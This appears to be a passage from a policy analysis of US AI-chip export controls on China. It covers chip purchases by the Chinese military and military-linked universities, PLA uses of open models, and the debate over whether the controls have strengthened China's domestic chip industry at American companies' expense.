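The quantities seem to be small. If each of the 540 records was for one server with eight chips, the total would be about 4,300 chips, or 3% of CNAS's central estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone. A few contracts were much bigger. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded one worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. That averages $116,000 a server, while a server with eight H100s might cost $300,000 or more. Many of the servers therefore probably had cheaper chips or no accelerators.

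A military unit can also rent chips inside China. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a $2.8 million contract for GPU time. The chips stay in a civilian data centre, and the military sends its work there. Export controls work mainly at the border, so they do little to stop the military from using chips that are already in China and shared by many customers.

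### Purchases by military-linked universities

The evidence of actual purchases is stronger for universities. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each (C4ADS 2026). Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products, which made the chips harder for US regulators to spot.

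Reuters later reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes the clearest case, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a little-known local supplier for 874,700 yuan, or about $130,000. If the price covered only the chips, the university paid more than twice the usual $25,000 per chip.

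The university's cybersecurity school had also signed two seven-month contracts in January, each for a server with eight H200s. Nvidia didn't ship its first licensed H200s to China until about August, so those chips either had entered China illegally or were in a data centre abroad. Allowing H200 sales didn't create this channel, though licensed chips could make it easier to use.

Bloomberg found that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's H200 chips, and that more than 25 universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. It found no evidence that any of them had broken US export rules, and couldn't tell whether the seven had obtained the H200s. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI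 products* (2026) reports that the center, another blacklisted institution, is still acquiring Nvidia's AI products.

A purchase by one of these universities isn't necessarily for military use. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. Its cybersecurity school, which sends many graduates to military units, is a more worrying customer.

### How the military uses open models

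*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track ships and submarines, recognise faces, plan operations, produce deepfakes and jam satellite signals. One tender called for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most of the budgets were small, and many projects had to be finished within three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting.

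*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later article by McFaul and Bresnick from the same project, shows that the PLA builds on models that Chinese companies have released openly. It describes tenders for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of drones and support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent penetration", meaning automated break-ins to computer networks.

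Chinese military researchers have also used American open models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a chatbot for military intelligence. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company couldn't enforce them because anyone could download the model.

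American models can also reach the PLA indirectly. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100s to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by further training one of Meta's Llama models.

### How many chips these uses need

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than building one. If each of the 100,000 dialogue records was 1,000 tokens long, the set would total 100 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on it once would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A server with eight H200s running at 30% of its rated speed could do that in about five hours. The same server would need about 300 years to do the 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations that building a model like Kimi K3 may have taken.

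Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said a server of this size was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. But its memory limits the choice of model. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, enough to hold DeepSeek's R1 at one byte per parameter. They could hold the newer V4-Pro only by storing its parameters less precisely.

The table compares military uses with the training of large models.

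| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open model to a military task | 8 |
| PLA laboratory's tender for modelling radar and infrared signals | 16 H100s |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's airflow and structural simulations | At least 24 A100s |
| Running a chatbot for two million soldiers at once | About 21,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Training Kimi K3 (DePue's estimate) | Thousands of Blackwells for two to three months |
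| Training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | More than 50,000 Chinese accelerators |
| The largest training runs outside China | Hundreds of thousands |

The chatbot figure uses the speed that Huawei's researchers measured with R1, and two million is roughly the size of the PLA's active force. Even that many chips would be only 1.4% of Huawei's 2026 output. Continuously analysing video from thousands of drones and satellites could take many more chips, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

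Armed forces use data-centre chips to develop weapons and to run large systems for targeting and managing data. Drones and missiles rarely need such chips themselves. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, which advises officials on AI, told Bloomberg that putting a GPU into a weapon would be "a complete waste".

Smuggled chips can easily supply the smaller military uses. CNAS estimates that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. If enforcement had stopped 90% of them, 14,000 would still have got through, more than three times the rough total for all the tenders WireScreen found.

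### Does the PLA need American chips?

Nvidia argues that China's military doesn't need American AI chips. A spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think that the military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang has said that China's military can't rely on American chips because of the security risk.

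Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute answers that the PLA has no realistic alternative to Nvidia's chips, because they are better than Huawei's and Huawei doesn't make enough. Both sides overstate their case. China doesn't have millions of chips to spare, since Huawei can't meet demand at home. But the PLA needs only a small share of Huawei's output, and Beijing could order Huawei to serve it first.

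The PLA may already be moving towards Chinese chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred tenders from 2025 and found that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claimed to rely only on domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters, whose report on his work ran in BusinessWorld, couldn't confirm this. According to WireScreen, military buyers often tried to put Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. A contractor's claim to use domestic hardware may therefore be true of the server but not the chips inside it.

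Convenience is a likely reason the PLA keeps asking for Nvidia chips when it could use Huawei's, since many researchers have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA. If so, the PLA would need time and effort to adapt to a complete cutoff, but it would probably lose few capabilities permanently.

### Direct failure and indirect success

The controls seem to have failed at Estevez's aim of keeping sensitive technology from China's military. Blacklisted institutions have bought or rented restricted chips in quantities too small for customs officers to have much chance of stopping them. An earlier CSET policy brief found that the PLA was ordering American-designed AI chips despite tighter restrictions. The brief argued that an embargo on AI chips for all of China would have serious limitations and could harm US interests.

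McFaul and Bresnick make the best case for the controls. The PLA buys commercial models, and as far as McFaul and Bresnick know, private companies rather than the state build China's best ones. Those companies have trained mostly on American-designed chips, so restricting the chips should slow their model development and, in time, the PLA's adoption of AI.

In November 2026, the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China still had a significant shortage of computing power compared with the United States, mainly because of the export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The commission also found that the PLA was trying to get around the controls.

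The indirect argument is sound but limited, because a lag of four to eight months in China's best models is a small handicap for most of the uses in the tenders. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s chose models well below the frontier. The PLA could also run an open American model on its own servers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which roughly matched DeepSeek-V3.1, so slowing DeepSeek would have done little to hold the PLA back.

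Hacking is the main exception, as Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in the British and American hacking tests. A few months' delay could matter a great deal to a Cyberspace Force unit trying to find and exploit flaws before anyone fixes them. The controls therefore probably limit China's offensive cyber operations more than its use of AI for planning or surveillance.

The total supply of chips will also matter more if the PLA moves from trials to running AI across all its forces. It would then compete for chips with Alibaba, Tencent and other civilian companies. Beijing could give the PLA priority, but that would take computing power away from the companies that build its models.

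### What the public records leave out

The CSET study covers only public documents, and found no requests for major weapons systems among them. The most sensitive projects presumably go through classified channels, where the quantities could be much larger. The tenders also don't show whether the PLA adopted what it bought, or how well it worked.

Outsiders can't easily check the public evidence either. The tenders CSET studied are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive. If the PLA publishes fewer tenders in future, a fall in the number that mention Nvidia might mean only that the PLA has become more secretive.

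Estimates of smuggling don't fill the gap, because they rarely separate military buyers from commercial ones. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, estimates that Chinese companies and the military together have $10 billion worth of restricted chips. At $25,000 each, that would be 400,000 chips, more than 90 times the rough total for the WireScreen tenders. Unless classified purchases are enormous, nearly all of those chips went to companies.

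## Have the controls sped up China's chip industry at America's expense?

The controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster, mainly by sending them customers who used to prefer foreign products. They have also reduced Nvidia's sales in China, though the company sells everything it can make to buyers elsewhere. The extra domestic production probably hasn't made up for the computing power China has lost. Critics who say the controls are backfiring expect that to change as Chinese companies improve.

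### The backfire argument

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank whose supporters include corporations, makes this argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). Five years ago, he writes, Chinese AI companies relied on Nvidia's chips and wrote their software for them. He says the controls made that supply unreliable, since a new rule could ban a chip that companies had built their plans around. Chinese companies therefore turned to domestic suppliers, above all Huawei, which used the extra demand to expand its research and production. Castro accepts that the controls delayed China, but he doesn't consider a delay a success if it produces a stronger competitor.

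CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips, since they could now lose their foreign supply at any time. Beijing had pressed them to buy Chinese for decades, with poor results, because foreign chips were generally better. The paper suggests that the controls may be achieving a shift that Chinese planners could not.

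Nvidia makes a commercial version of the argument. It told investors in November 2025 that America must "win the support of every developer", including those in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Washington forced the company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei.

Scarcity may also have made Chinese engineers better at using weak chips, as the gains in utilisation on Huawei's Ascends suggest. Another sign is that some chipmakers now get new models running on their hardware faster. According to *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal 中金在线, most Chinese chipmakers took more than ten days to get DeepSeek's R1 running after its release in January 2025, but several had another Chinese developer's Step 5 Preview running on the day it was released in October 2026. However, running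 a finished model is much easier than training one.

### What Chinese chipmakers have gained

Cambricon's results fit Castro's account well. Its revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), and its profit rose 123%, according to TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves*. ByteDance has reportedly ordered 200,000 of its chips in advance. Cambricon's research spending rose only 30%, to 702 million yuan, so it fell from about 19% of revenue to 12%. Nvidia takes in more revenue in a day than Cambricon did in those six months.

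Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion this year, an increase of at least 60%, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors now that TSMC can't, also benefits.

CXMT's large profits are much weaker evidence, because the shortage of ordinary memory would have raised them with or without the controls.

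Chinese toolmakers have gained too. They held 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS. Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is lower, at just over 25%. CSIS thinks the gains probably came from equipment for older types of chips. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for two heating steps on SMIC's 28 nm lines.

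### A policy older than the controls

Beijing set up its main chip investment fund in September 2014. The government's industrial plan called for domestic companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. Public funding has reached an estimated $150 billion, nearly three times what the US CHIPS Act authorised in 2022. But Chinese companies supplied only about 30% of the country's demand in 2025.

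This history weakens the claim that the controls provoked Beijing into seeking self-sufficiency, but it doesn't refute the CSIS argument, which is about customers. Chinese toolmakers gained little market share between 2014 and 2021, despite the money, because few chipmakers wanted their machines. Their share rose much faster after the controls.

The timing also has other explanations. CSIS finds that the shift to domestic products is clearest in older types of chip, most of which China can still import freely. It suggests that buyers of these chips are hedging against future controls, following government instructions, or choosing Chinese products because they have become competitive. The controls account for the first motive and perhaps some of the second. CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell 9.8% in 2022 after the controls began, but they were in force for less than three months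 of that year, so most of the fall must have had another cause.

The controls have increased demand for Huawei's chips while limiting how many it can make. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, largely because of the HBM ban, so it can't take full advantage of its protected market.

### What a rising domestic share shows

Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market can rise even if they make no more chips, so the growth that critics often cite doesn't prove that the controls backfired. Suppose a country buys 100 chips, 30 of them domestic. If imports fall from 70 to 30 the next year and domestic output stays at 30, the domestic share rises from 30% to 50%, but the country gets 60 new chips instead of 100.

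IDC's shipment figures make it possible to separate the two effects. Baptista and Pan report the totals for the first half of 2026 and the changes from a year earlier, and 中金在线 puts the domestic share at about 64%. The 2025 column below is calculated from those figures, assuming that AMD sold half its annual total in the first half of that year.

| | First half of 2025 (estimate) | First half of 2026 |
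|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 610,000 | 1,290,000 |
| Nvidia chips | 1,210,000 | 680,000 |
| Other foreign chips | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,900,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Domestic share | 32% | 64% |

Chinese companies roughly doubled their shipments, but the fall in imports contributed about as much to the rise in the domestic share. The growth in Chinese shipments alone would have lifted that share from 32% to 50%, and the fall in imports alone would have lifted it to 46%. The total number of chips rose by only about 6%, in a year when American companies greatly increased their spending on computing power.

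Analysts also disagree about the share in 2026, largely because they count different things. CSIS cites an earlier projection of 50% from TrendForce, a market research firm. By August, TrendForce expected Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). For general-purpose GPUs, 中金在线 gives an unattributed forecast of only 9.6%. That category seems to exclude Huawei's Ascends, which IDC classes as non-GPU chips.

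Nvidia's sales in China are the largest uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* says the company officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, and Huang put its market share at zero in May. IDC counted 678,000 but didn't specify the models or whether it included smuggled chips. Smuggling alone is unlikely to explain that many chips. If IDC's count is too high, the domestic share is close to TrendForce's 90%, but China also received far fewer chips than the table suggests.

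The shortage could worsen even if the 90% forecast is right. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% this year, but its *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between computing demand and supply, with advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging all severely constrained.

### Orders to buy Chinese

Beijing has pushed companies to switch to Chinese chips. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The government has since discouraged purchases of American AI chips, subsidised electricity for data centres that use Chinese ones, and reportedly planned to cap the number of advanced chips companies may import. Tom's Hardware has reported a draft $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese.

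These orders show that many Chinese companies still want foreign hardware. Executives in a Bloomberg survey expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. That is a rapid rise, but it leaves more than half of the money for foreign chips. If Nvidia could sell freely and there were no such orders, Huawei would probably lose many customers.

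The policy also slows some Chinese AI developers, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Wendy Chang of MERICS calls the policy "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete without harming AI development.

Castro acknowledges that Chinese agencies have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington has eased its restrictions. He takes this as evidence that the controls did lasting damage. If he is right, loosening the rules now would recover little of the lost market.

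### Selling Chinese chips abroad

A stronger Chinese industry would harm American companies more if it took their customers in other countries. So far China exports few AI chips. Tom's Hardware has reported that Huawei will enter the South Korean market with Atlas systems of 8,192 Ascend 950s each, but Huawei has few chips to spare. Ten such systems would use more than 5% of Huawei's 2026 output.

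China's capacity to make older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the global total, according to CSIS. Its analysts suggest this expansion may have been an unforeseen result of the controls. State funding was driving it long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies another reason to invest in chips they could still make without restricted machines.

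### What American companies have lost

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the first full year after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. It fell only after the US government halted sales of the H20 in spring 2025. The table's figures come from Nvidia's annual accounts, as copied in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and are grouped by the country where the customer has its headquarters.

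| Year ending | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| January 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| January 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

These figures give only a rough idea of the loss, because they cover all Nvidia's products and would include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. If Chinese sales had grown as fast as the rest of Nvidia's business in the year to January 2026, they would have reached about $47 billion. The shortfall is $27 billion, or an eighth of Nvidia's revenue. The controls didn't cause all of it, because Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20. Separately, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it no longer needed.

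The lost sales don't seem to have limited Nvidia's research. It can't make enough chips to fill its orders, so a chip it doesn't sell in China usually goes to someone else. Its revenue in the October 2026 quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). In that quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than the estimated shortfall for a whole year. The argument about research will matter more if demand for AI chips slows and Nvidia has chips to spare.

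The latest controls could even help some American companies. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that data centres in Malaysia may rent their Nvidia chips to American companies once the November rule cuts off their Chinese customers.

American toolmakers have more reason to worry because China has been a large market for them, and their Chinese rivals now make comparable machines for some steps of chipmaking. In 2025 several American toolmakers told CSIS researchers that their Chinese sales were growing, but far more slowly than they would have if customers weren't replacing American equipment, a practice CSIS calls "design-out". The companies would benefit from looser rules, and their sales in China had grown faster than elsewhere until 2024. But a customer that redesigns its production line around Chinese machines may not switch back, so the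 toolmakers' losses could last longer than Nvidia's.

### Minerals as leverage

China has also retaliated directly. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes early steps in 2023, when Beijing barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after Chinese regulators failed to approve it. Minerals have given Beijing more leverage, since China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. It has used them as follows:

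- In July 2023, Beijing began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.
- In December 2024, it banned sales of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Most observers saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
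- In April 2025, as Trump imposed new tariffs, it restricted seven rare earth elements. It widened those controls in October.
- In November 2025, after Trump and Xi reached a truce, it suspended the December 2024 ban and the October controls for a year.

Beijing has since extended both suspensions, though only briefly. The pause on the wider rare earth controls runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place.

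China's retaliation softened American policy. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, credits Beijing's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The clearest concession on chips came in November 2025, when BIS suspended its extension of the Entity List to the affiliates of listed companies. The Associated Press reports that Trump has also suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

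But the effect has limits. Washington kept its bans on HBM and EUV machines throughout, and it restricted remote access in November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings, but it still extended the pause on the minerals ban eight days after BIS announced the rule. The H20 and H200 approvals are harder to attribute to minerals, because Nvidia was lobbying for them and Washington wanted a share of the proceeds.

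Only some of this retaliation results from the chip controls, since Beijing imposed the April 2025 restrictions during a dispute over tariffs. A version of Castro's argument also applies to Beijing, because each time it restricts minerals, it gives American buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. US officials have urged other major economies to pay for such projects too.

### How to test the claims

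If controls create customers for Chinese suppliers, domestic products should gain customers fastest where the rules are strictest. Researchers could test this by comparing products that BIS restricted in 2022 with similar unrestricted ones, before and after the rules began. Domestic suppliers' gains in older, unrestricted chips suggest that the controls are only part of the explanation, but fear of future controls could also have caused those gains. Surveys asking buyers why they switched would help to distinguish that fear from other causes.

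It would be a better test of whether the change is permanent if Beijing let companies buy H200s freely. If they still chose Huawei, that would strongly support Castro's view. Buying American chips instead would mean that Beijing's orders are the main thing protecting Huawei's market. For now, the Bloomberg survey suggests that companies would buy American chips.

The test of harm to America's chip industry is whether research spending fell at companies that depended heavily on Chinese sales, relative to similar companies that didn't. Interviews like those in the CSIS study can show that sales grew too slowly, but not whether the companies cut research as a result. Nvidia is a poor test case because worldwide demand has more than replaced its lost Chinese revenue.

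Patent counts are hard to interpret. Cambricon applied for 55 patents in the first half of 2026 and received 101 new invention patents. The grants are probably for work done in earlier years, some of it perhaps before the controls, and a count doesn't measure the inventions' importance. Cambricon's research spending is more informative. It rose by less than a third while sales doubled.
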